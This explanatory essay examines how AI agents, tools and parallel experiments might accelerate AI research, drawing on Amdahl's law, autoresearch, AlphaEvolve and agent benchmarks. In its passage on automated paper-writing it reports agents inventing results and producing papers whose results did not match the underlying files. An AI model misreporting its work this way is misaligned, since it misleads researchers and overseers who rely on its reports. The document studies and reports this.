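# How tools and parallel experiments could speed up AI research, and what limits the gain

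## The research cycle and what sets its speed

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, gathering data, writing the software that trains models and testing the resulting models. Agents do a growing share of this work. These are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a code editor, and reading the output. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

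The research speed-up is progress per year with AI help divided by progress per year without it. At a speed-up of 2, a field makes two years' progress in one. An agent that writes code ten times faster than a person does not produce a speed-up of 10, because writing code is only part of research. Most AI research repeats the same steps: choosing an idea, building a test of it, running the test, analysing the result and deciding what to do next. The speed of this research cycle depends on every step.

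### One turn of the cycle

A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a text. The training recipe specifies which texts to use and in what proportions, how to structure the network, and how large each adjustment should be. The size of the adjustments is called the learning rate, and engineers usually lower it as training goes on.

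Suppose a researcher suspects that her team lowers the learning rate too early, and that the model would learn more if the rate stayed high for longer. To test this, she edits the training code and picks a model small enough to train with little computing power. She holds the data, model size and computing power constant, so that only the learning rate differs between the old recipe and the new one. She also needs an evaluator, a program that scores each model, in this case by measuring how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. Her first attempt may well crash, and she then has to find the bug before relaunching the job.

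Then two models train side by side, one on each recipe, for hours or days. The new recipe comes out slightly ahead. The gap may be real or may come from lucky starting numbers, and it may disappear in a larger model. She can repeat the test from different starting numbers, try it at a larger scale, alter the schedule or drop the idea, and her choice begins the next cycle. A change that survives enough cycles goes into the core training run, which is large and expensive and produces the company's next main model. OpenAI describes the same path inside its own research organisation, and notes that a failure at any point can constrain the entire loop.

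In practice, researchers don't always follow these steps in order. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and found that they move back and forth between the steps. A step can also contain smaller cycles, as when a researcher building an experiment hits a bug, guesses its cause, and tests the guess. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working.

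The interviews also revealed a mismatch between the most important steps and the most time-consuming ones. Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing a hypothesis were extremely important, yet by their accounts these steps took little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and potentially very time-consuming. Running experiments was more of a burden at larger scale. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned it, while one who worked on large ones described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs. Eight interviews are weak evidence for any figure, and they took place before agents could take over much of the coding. Still, they suggest why coding tools could save researchers many hours without affecting the decisions that matter most to a project's success.

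### Six phases of AI research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in six phases. O\*NET is a database that economists use to split American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI made its own list because O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too broad to show which parts of AI research a machine can do.

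| Phase | What it covers | In the learning-rate example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Picking this idea over others; later, whether to test it at larger scale |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Settling the new schedule, the model size and the comparison |
| Build | Code and datasets | Editing the training code, writing the evaluator |
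| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Training both models and watching for faults |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Comparing the scores and asking whether the gap is luck |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Persuading the team that owns the core recipe |

Epoch AI divided the phases into smaller tasks, so that "Run", for instance, includes monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping a public service stable. It split a task wherever the parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. They also warn that a list based on how humans work could entirely miss the important changes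 if AI systems make progress in some other way. For example, an agent that can pass what it knows directly to other agents may never need to write a summary memo.

### Throughput, wall-clock time and progress

Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish, however many machines are working. Throughput is the number of experiments finished per hour or day. Suppose a training run takes four days on one machine. A laboratory with twenty machines finishes five runs a day on average, which is twenty times the throughput of a laboratory with one machine, but the wall-clock time of each run is still four days.

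How much time parallel experiments save depends on whether the experiments need one another's results. With twenty machines, a researcher can start runs of twenty learning-rate schedules on Monday and compare the results on Friday. If she needs each result to design the next experiment, five of these four-day experiments take at least twenty days, and the other nineteen machines don't shorten that. Those twenty days are serial time, the wall-clock time taken by steps that must follow one another.

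Throughput can also rise without speeding up progress. Lines of code, hours of agent work and experiments launched measure activity. Research output is the findings that hold up. Progress is improvement in the models themselves, including algorithmic progress, which lets a model reach the same performance with less computing power. A team could test a hundred schedules in the time it once took to test ten, a tenfold rise in activity, and make no progress because none was better than the one it started with.

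*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents produced many papers but little sound research. Three commercially available agents carried out computer science research on their own, from the idea to the finished paper, and produced 117 papers at about $9 each. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, against 5.42 for human submissions to a leading machine learning conference. When reviewers could also open the code and the logs, the scores fell sharply, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. Some reported invented results, and others rested on experiments too small to support their claims. Counting the papers would not have revealed these problems. The agents used models from the first months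 of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

Progress is harder to measure than activity, and the measurements come later. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) separates what AI contributes to the inputs of research from any acceleration in what research delivers. Acceleration shows up only after a finished model has the new abilities, and an analyst must then work out how much of the gain came from human researchers and how much from additional computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it also takes a long time to learn whether a single change to an algorithm improved a model. Labels vary too. In November 2026 OpenAI listed lines of code and numbers of experiments under "outputs", next to an index of model capability, although only the index bears on progress by the definitions used here.

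### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer design relates the speed of one step to the speed of the whole process. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that using many processors in parallel can speed up a computer only so much, because part of the work has to happen in sequence. The same rule applies to any process in which only some steps get faster.

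Let the whole process take one unit of time, and let a fraction p of it become k times faster. That fraction now takes p/k, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a stage takes a fraction p of the total time, making it k times faster can't make the whole process more than 1/(1 − p) times faster, however large k is. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which generating a candidate design takes 20% of the total time. Making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, and making it instantaneous would make the process 1.25 times faster.

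Suppose a research cycle lasts ten days, with one day for the idea, four for coding, four for running the experiment and one for analysis. An agent makes the coding ten times faster and the analysis five times faster.

| Step | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 4 | 0.4 |
| Running | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.2 |
| Whole cycle | 10 | 5.6 |

The speed-up is 10/5.6, or about 1.8. A coding agent that made coding a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise it only to 1.9. If everything except running experiments took no time, the cycle would still last four days and the speed-up would be 2.5.

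Running the experiment took up 40% of the original ten-day cycle and takes up 71% of the shortened 5.6-day cycle. Halving the running time would therefore make the shortened cycle almost 1.6 times faster, compared with 1.25 times for the original. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own work, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks.

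Zhang and colleagues timed their three agents and found a similar imbalance. All three spent most of their wall-clock time on the experiment stage, though this includes writing the experimental code as well as waiting for it to run, so it overstates the time spent waiting. A full cycle took 13.0 hours with Claude Code, 6.8 with Codex and 4.1 with Kimi Code. Kimi Code was also the least trustworthy, and the results in 77% of its papers did not match the files behind them. The researchers link its short times to its failure to use all the computing time it had for experiments.

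Amdahl's formula assumes that steps follow one another in a fixed order, but in research they often don't. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the elapsed time of a real project depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. If a shared cluster accepts new jobs only on Mondays, finishing the code on Wednesday instead of Friday saves no time, and in that case even a speed-up of 1.8 is too optimistic an estimate.

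The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, but a researcher with spare time can do more. In the original ten-day cycle, she is busy for six days and waits for four. If she starts a new project whenever she would otherwise be waiting, she can begin one every six days. With the agent, each project needs only 1.6 days of her attention, so she can begin almost four times as many. Each still takes 5.6 days to finish, and together they need almost four times as much computing power. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) links this way of using agents to Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl in which extra processors are used to do more work in the same time. The paper predicts that the benefit will go to routine problems, because its model assumes that the novel part of a task always has to wait for a human to think it through. The paper's simulations do not test this assumption.

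### Shortening every step

In the ten-day example, the agent did not help with the idea or shorten the run. Forecasters dispute the bolder claim that AI could shorten every step and run many cycles at once. An agent might propose ideas in minutes and rewrite the training code so that the same experiment finishes sooner. If the idea took a fifth of a day and the run took two days, the cycle would fall to 2.8 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 before counting any gain from parallel copies.

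*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where researchers, policy experts and forecasters discussed the prospect of AI automating AI research. Some participants expected AI to take over a growing share of the work and remove early bottlenecks along the way, perhaps with each gain speeding up the next. Others held what the report calls the Amdahl's law model, in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes or operate data centres, so those tasks limit the overall pace. An intermediate view was that research might move very fast but keep requiring new kinds of contribution that only people could make.

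Even people who assume AI has an enormous advantage in thinking expect limits on how much it can speed up research. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human. Even with 900 times as much research labour, the interviews pointed to computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated an 18% chance that AI progress would triple in speed in the next few years, with six years of progress happening in two, assuming AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

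Evidence from partial automation may not settle the disagreement between people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau. Toner and colleagues found that the first group counts each newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest. The second group replies that the tasks automated so far were the easiest to specify and check.

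## How an AI agent uses tools to run experiments

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or start a training run by itself. An agent pairs the model with a second program, called the harness, that can do these things. The harness offers the model a set of tools, which are operations such as editing a file or running a command, with a short description of what each tool does and what information it needs.

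Suppose an agent takes over the learning-rate experiment. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names the editing tool, the file, the line to replace and the new line. The harness recognises the format, checks that the agent has permission, makes the edit and adds a line to the conversation confirming it. The model then reads the conversation again, including the new line, and writes its next request, perhaps to run the first few steps of training. If the code crashes, the harness adds the error message to the conversation as text, and the model has to work out what to change. This continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a request, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or money. The pattern dates from 2022 and 2023, when ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Toolformer trained one to decide when to call a calculator or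 a search engine.

Calling a tool does not change the model's weights, so whatever the agent learns during a task is kept in the text of the conversation, which has a maximum length, or in files it can reopen. The harness therefore has to limit how much output it returns to the agent. The harness described in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts long outputs to 16 kilobytes.

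The agents tried to improve small training programs. In a typical session, an agent used tools that needed little computing before those that needed a lot. It read and edited the program, then called a syntax check, which took milliseconds, and a tool that packed the program and compared its size with the limit for that task. It then submitted a trial, which could occupy eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for up to ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation. The request had to include a one-sentence hypothesis and a prediction of how much the score would change. When the job ended, the call returned the score, the timing and, if the program had crashed, the line where it failed.

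### What each type of tool adds

| Tool | What comes back | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Papers, documentation, other people's code | Facts and ideas that the model lacks |
| Code execution | Output, scores or an error message | A record of what the program actually does |
| Debugger | The state of a program at the point of failure | Clues to the cause of a bug |
| Profiler | Time and memory used by each part of a program | The location of the slow parts |
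| Job scheduler | Status and logs of runs on shared machines | Long or large experiments |
| Simulator | Predicted behaviour of a chip, molecule or robot | A test without the physical object |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | Verification of a mathematical result |

Profilers are useful for writing kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU or similar chip. Faster kernels shorten the running step of the research cycle. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, and it is often hard to tell from the code why one is slow. *AVO* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that tuned kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These kernels computed attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to others in the text. The agent's conversation accumulated compiler messages and profiler results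 alongside the record of its earlier edits. The developers used the agent they use for ordinary software work, and added only reference material on the subject and a program to score each kernel.

An agent may not use its tools well. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents access to a database of research papers, a web search engine and public collections of models and datasets. The instructions strongly encouraged the agents to look for ideas in the literature, but they rarely did. About 15% of the main agent's tool calls ended in an error.

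An agent that can run code can also build tools for itself. In one *AI4AI-Bench* task (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents had to combine 72 versions of an image-recognition model into one. Testing a combination with the software provided took about 190 seconds. One agent cut this to 0.38 seconds, 500 times faster, by loading the relevant parts of all 72 models into GPU memory and preparing the test images in advance. It could then compare five methods of combining the models and search directly for good proportions in which to mix them. Few submissions included this kind of preparation, but it shows how an agent can run experiments faster without new hardware.

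### One file, one score: autoresearch

The simplest automatic version of the research cycle is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It has three files that matter (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits the first, which contains the model, the training loop and the method for adjusting the model's numbers. The second prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not modify it. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, which the human writes and revises.

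The agent changes the training file and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The evaluator then measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text that was not in its training data. Fewer bits mean better predictions. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

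The five-minute limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each piece of text but get through less text in the time, and the score reflects both. However, the best recipe depends on the hardware, since a faster GPU can do more training in five minutes. Karpathy accepts that people with different machines can't compare their results.

Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on nanochat, his program for training small language models. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, according to Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*. He then applied all of them to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer model, the changes carried over to a 24-layer one, and the "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the wall-clock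 time that a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a combined score from 22 tests. The transfer to the larger model matters more than the number of experiments, because improvements found on small models often disappear at larger scale.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that autoresearch is far more powerful than those methods because it uses a language model that can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet. The evidence is mixed. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over numerical settings and did worse than two classical search methods that use no language model. But Karpathy later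 told the agent to take ideas from a related project, and by his account it proposed new components for the model as well as new settings. Some of them helped, and that round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. A classical search over a fixed list of settings could not have proposed those components.

Autoresearch also works on an easy version of the problem. Its training file had about 630 lines, while the software that trains a leading company's main model is vastly larger. The agent was improving a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so it was not improving itself. Karpathy still expects every leading laboratory to use the method. Kahn reports that Karpathy described many agents tuning small models together and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger models, for any measure that can be evaluated reasonably efficiently.

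An agent that keeps or reverts each change in turn can end up with harmful ones, because a change that helped at first may do harm after later changes. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a similar contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It then had them remove the components of the finished recipe one at a time. The most thorough round, which also retuned some settings, saved about 20 more training steps, because some of the components were making the recipe worse. Some apparent gains may also never have been real, and this risk grows with the number of changes tried.

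The loop also runs experiments one at a time. Each edit starts from the version selected based on the previous result, so 100 experiments take 100 times as long as one. However, a later version of the loop runs on 16 GPUs at once.

### A population of programs: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a database of many programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program that works but may be poor, and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the next steps. The system puts programs from the database into a prompt, and language models write modified versions. It compiles the new programs, runs them through the evaluator and ranks them. It then adds the best correct ones to the database so that it can use them in later prompts.

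*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation and the evaluator determining which programs survive. A database that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with near-copies of a single program. One remedy is to divide the programs into groups, or islands, that develop mostly separately. Another is to keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if the short one scores lower overall. A lower-scoring program that autoresearch would have discarded may then lead to a better one after several more changes. The drawback is that many evaluations go to programs that are not the current best.

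Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important kernel in the Gemini language models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The second figure is much smaller because the kernel took up only a small part of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law. If the kernel took a fraction p of the training time, making it 1.23 times faster saved p × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19p. A saving of 1% means that p was about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. Still, cutting 1% from the cost of training a leading model saves a great deal of money, and the saving applies to every later run that uses the kernel.

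AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind writes that tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described it as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it had found better rules for deciding which data a chip should keep nearby, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. It has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to an announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The developer chose which successes to publish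 and did not report how many projects produced nothing, so these examples show what the method can achieve but not how often.

The figures also exclude some of the human work. Google DeepMind says that its researchers could set up most of their experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. A program that searches for a high score will exploit any requirement missing from the scoring rules. People often learn what they forgot to specify only by looking at the results, so they revise the evaluator several times before the automatic search is useful.

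### Learning from failed experiments

In the system that Ning and colleagues built, agents learned from a shared log of every trial, which recorded the hypothesis, the code change, the score, the time taken and the reason for any failure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and each had a specialism, such as the model's structure or the method for adjusting its parameters. People chose the tasks, specialisms and evaluators, but they did not select ideas or repair code once a run began.

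The main runs covered three tasks and 1,197 trials:

- In Parameter Golf, agents had to train the best possible text predictor in ten minutes, with the code and model together taking up less than 16 megabytes. The agents cut the error measure by 0.81% from the best public recipe in 900 trials.
- In a version of nanochat, they had to raise the model's score on the same set of tests that defines the time to GPT-2, with at most 90 minutes of training. The score rose from 0.162 to 0.224, a gain of 38.7%, in 200 trials.
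- In an image-recognition task, they had to train a model to 96% accuracy as quickly as possible. Training time fell by 4.59%, from 26.4 seconds to 25.1, in 97 trials.

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 set a new best score, 592 ran without improving on it, and 560 crashed, broke a limit or failed in some other way. Some of these failures were still useful because the log recorded them. In Parameter Golf, the log showed that one idea gave a good score but made the submission 2,056 bytes too large, and a later trial saved enough space elsewhere to fit the idea within the limit. In the image task, a very fast recipe narrowly missed 96% accuracy, and a later agent recovered the accuracy by changing how training began.

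The 38.7% gain on nanochat began when an agent noticed that part of the attention calculation was using a slow routine and switched all 12 layers to a faster one. Later agents read in the log that time was left over, and used it to train on much more text. Because the gain comes partly from fixing a recipe that ran inefficiently on those machines, it is weak evidence of how far agents could improve a recipe that experts had already tuned for their own hardware. The 0.81% gain over a competitive public record is better evidence of that.

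| System | What it keeps | What the next attempt builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | One current version of the training file | That version |
| AlphaEvolve | A database of varied, high-scoring programs | A sample from the database |
| Ning and colleagues | A log of all trials, with the code of successful ones | The best version or another earlier success |

Ning and colleagues also compared the same model with and without the log. Each group of agents had 200 trials on Parameter Golf, started from the same program, had the same specialisms and saw the same current best score. One group could read the log and had tools for opening and comparing earlier versions of the code. The other group had neither, but could still edit code and run trials. The agents with the log found 16 improvements, and those without it found 3, the last of them in trial 75. Over all 200 trials, the agents with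 the log reduced the error measure by more than twice as much.

Part of the difference arose because the log showed that the best recipe already used almost all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation, so most additions pushed it over the limit. Agents without the log ran over in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19.0% for those with it. Running over the limit can't explain all of the difference, though. In a third run, ten agents could read the log but had identical instructions instead of specialisms, and they ran over in 59.0% of trials but still found 10 improvements. Each condition was run only once, so the exact numbers could easily differ in a second run. The test also doesn't show the effect of tools such as code execution, because every group had them.

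The researchers report that their agents combined and repaired known techniques, but none proposed anything as new as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. They write that the method works best when failures quickly produce short, trustworthy messages. It is much less suited to questions without an automatic test.

### Where agents fail

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, was the first test of AI agents on research engineering to include human experts. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents found easy gains quickly but made poor use of extra time. Later tests gave stronger models harder tasks and revealed more about why this happened.

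Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym from five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring program and comparison methods, but removed its new method. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the strongest comparison method. The main agent ran on GPT-5, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use for each run. It beat the strongest comparison method in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks that made up the five projects. In the successful run, which was about explaining predictions from time series, the agent's method beat the original paper's method on the first of two measures, but on the second it scored below the strongest comparison method.

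To find the cause, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, as the conversation grew longer and the agent spent more of its work on retries and repeated experiments. In other runs, they told the agent the central idea of the missing method. That helped on some tasks, but in the cases they describe, the agent still fell short of the existing methods. On one task, it described the idea correctly but then built a data generator that never produced any data. This agent seems to have had more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them.

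The agent's ideas also lacked variety. In more than 20 runs on one of the tasks, every method it proposed was a variation on a single approach under a different name. Running more copies of an agent like this would mostly repeat the same experiment.

Another common failure was misreading the state of a long job. In one run, training froze and the log kept showing the same line, but the agent sent more than 55 messages checking on the job without noticing. The share of smaller tasks completed fell to 11.2% after Garikaparthi and colleagues added a tool that should have saved time by letting the agent start several jobs at once and check on them later. In one case, the agent started three jobs and cancelled them all after 52 minutes because it took their empty logs as a sign of failure. An experienced engineer would know that some programs write nothing to their logs for a long time.

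The same researchers also tried two agents with models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 62.6% of the smaller tasks and was strong at debugging, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 completed 43.2%. Both had twice the time and money of the ordinary runs, but the researchers judged that the main obstacles were still much the same.

In August 2026, Chi and colleagues tested more recent models on AI4AI-Bench, a set of ten research projects, each with a working training algorithm that the agent has to improve. The agent has four hours on one GPU and can check its ideas against a quick, approximate score. The software then uses the agent's code to train a model from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent could not run gives the final score. The original algorithm is trained and scored in the same way for comparison.

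Because the projects use different measures, the benchmark converts each result to a common scale. A useless model scores 0, the original algorithm 0.1 and the best result that the measure allows 1. A result x that is better than the original result b scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (m − b)

where m is the best possible result. (For measures where lower is better, the benchmark first reverses the direction.) In one project the original algorithm produced a model that solved 12.7% of a set of programming problems. An agent that raised this to 13.8% scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1/87.3, or 0.111.

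Six systems made 290 attempts at different settings and averaged 0.166. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent left the project with something worse than the original algorithm or no usable model. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191 and Kimi K3 at 0.174. The others were Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.6.

These averages look worse than they are because the top of the scale is a theoretical limit. In the programming project, for example, the small model has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and can't realistically solve every problem. No human experts attempted the tasks, so there are no human scores for comparison. At its medium setting, Claude Opus 5 beat the original algorithm on seven of the ten projects, within four hours each. It scored a perfect 1 on one of those seven, and without that project its average at that setting drops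 from 0.288 to 0.209.

Chi and colleagues could classify 263 of the agents' submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only settings such as the length of the training run, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to use. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for instance by giving it a different objective or new training examples. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made more of these changes, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes caused the better results.

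The perfect scores came from such a change. The project trained a model to solve board puzzles by trial and error, but some agents instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. Another agent, asked to shrink a language model by deleting some of its numbers, got an implausibly bad result on its first attempt. It traced the problem to a step that was overwriting the input of the model's first layer, and went on to improve substantially on the original result. The weaker runs in ResearchGym lacked this kind of debugging.

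Using more computation to reason before acting improved results. Many models have a setting for this, and between the lowest and highest levels, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64% and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the typical number of test runs within the four hours rose from 4 to 16, and the typical cost of a task rose from $1.69 to $34.60.

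Newer models have come out since, and agents are taking on longer engineering tasks. *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) describes an agent that wrote attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips without using any of Nvidia's ready-made kernel libraries. For the second generation, the agent wrote a family of kernels totalling 10,200 lines after its attempts with a single kernel had stalled. The kernels for both generations fit directly into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and hand any case they don't yet cover to a slower kernel that is known to work. *ForgeKernel* (November 2026) divides similar work between an agent on Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding agent on Claude Opus 5, and tests the results against kernels from expert-written libraries. Kernels suit agents well because a computer can check within moments whether a kernel's output is correct and how fast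 it runs, whereas a new training algorithm may need a 12-hour run before anyone knows whether it is better.

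## Running many experiments at once

Autoresearch tests one change at a time on one GPU, and each test takes five minutes. An agent with 16 GPUs could test 16 changes in that time, as long as none of them depended on another's result.

A researcher can run experiments in parallel if she can specify all of them before seeing any results. For example, she can compare six model sizes at once, or run a series of tests that each remove one component from a finished recipe. An experiment has to wait if its design depends on an earlier result. She can't tune the settings of the best model size until she knows which size that is, and she can't fix a bug until a crash or a strange score reveals it.

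Extra machines can sometimes remove the wait between rounds of experiments. Suppose a researcher wants the best of six model sizes and the best of eight learning rates. If she settles the size first, she needs two rounds and 14 experiments. If she tests every combination at once, she needs one round and 48 experiments, and she also finds any learning rate that works well only with a certain size. But a third setting with eight values would raise the total to 384, compared with 22 if she tested one setting at a time, so the method is practical for only a few settings.

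Each training run also has to proceed in order, because every adjustment to the model's numbers starts from the previous one. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems are inherently serial in this way. Their examples include mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, where each step depends on the one before, so parallel processors help little.

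### What extra tries are worth

Suppose a team has many ideas for changing a training recipe and can't tell in advance which are good. Some would improve the score and others would make it worse. Assume that the effects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero, and measure them in standard deviations. The team tests n ideas at once and keeps the best. Its expected gain is

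E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the chance that a single idea scores below x.

| Ideas tested at once | Expected gain from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Going from 100 machines to 1,000 adds only 0.7 to the expected gain. The team could gain far more by running experiments in successive rounds, each time testing ten new ideas on top of the best one from the round before. Ten such rounds would yield about 15, compared with 2.5 for 100 experiments in a single round.

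The comparison favors the slower method too much because it assumes that good ideas never run out and that the team can keep only one idea from each round. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes that worked together, and a team that had tested them all in parallel could have adopted most of them in one round. Extra tries are also worth more if a few ideas are much better than a bell curve would predict.

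In other searches, each result rules out some of the possibilities. Suppose the researcher wants the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. With one machine, she tests the middle of the range. If training is stable there, the answer lies in the upper half, and if not, in the lower half. Each test halves the range, so after four rounds she has narrowed it to 1/16 of its original width. With 16 machines, she can test 16 evenly spaced rates at once, which narrows the range to 1/17 in a single round. Sixteen machines make the search only about four times faster. In general, running m tests at once reduces the number of rounds by a factor of log₂(m + 1), so even 1,000 machines would make this search only about ten times faster.

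### Autoresearch on 16 GPUs

The makers of SkyPilot, a program that launches jobs on cloud machines and shared clusters, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs and had it run autoresearch overnight. In about eight hours, the agent submitted around 910 experiments, and about 700 returned valid results, or roughly 90 an hour. A single GPU can run about 10 an hour, because each experiment takes five minutes of training and about another minute for setup and thinking. Sixteen GPUs in constant use would have run 160 an hour, but the agent usually launched only 10 to 13 at a time, and some crashed.

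The model's error, measured in bits per byte, fell from 1.003 to 0.974. Most of the improvement came early.

| Experiments | What the agent worked on | Error at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | Basic training settings | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200 to 420 | The width of the model | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560 to 700 | The method for adjusting the model's numbers | 0.974 | 0.001 |
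| 700 to 910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | 0.974 | Under 0.0001 |

The first 200 experiments produced about three quarters of the total gain, and the last 210 produced almost none of it. With more GPUs, the agent would have reached that plateau sooner. According to SkyPilot, getting past it would have required new ideas about the model's structure or longer training runs.

Some of the later gains may not be real. The agent had 13 H100 GPUs and three faster H200s, and it found that identical code scored about 0.005 better on an H200 because the faster chip gets through more training in five minutes. The score of 0.975 came from an H200. If the previous score of 0.977 came from an H100, the faster chip could account for the whole 0.002 difference.

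After this discovery, the agent began, without being told to, to screen ideas on the H100s and repeat the best two or three on the H200s. The ranking of ideas could change with the hardware. For example, one learning-rate setting sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s.

Having 16 GPUs also changed how the agent searched. It tested six model widths in one round, saw that the score improved steadily with width, and chose the widest of the six. SkyPilot suggests that an agent with one GPU might have tried a slightly wider model, seen no benefit and moved on. That is plausible, but nobody ran a one-GPU agent for comparison.

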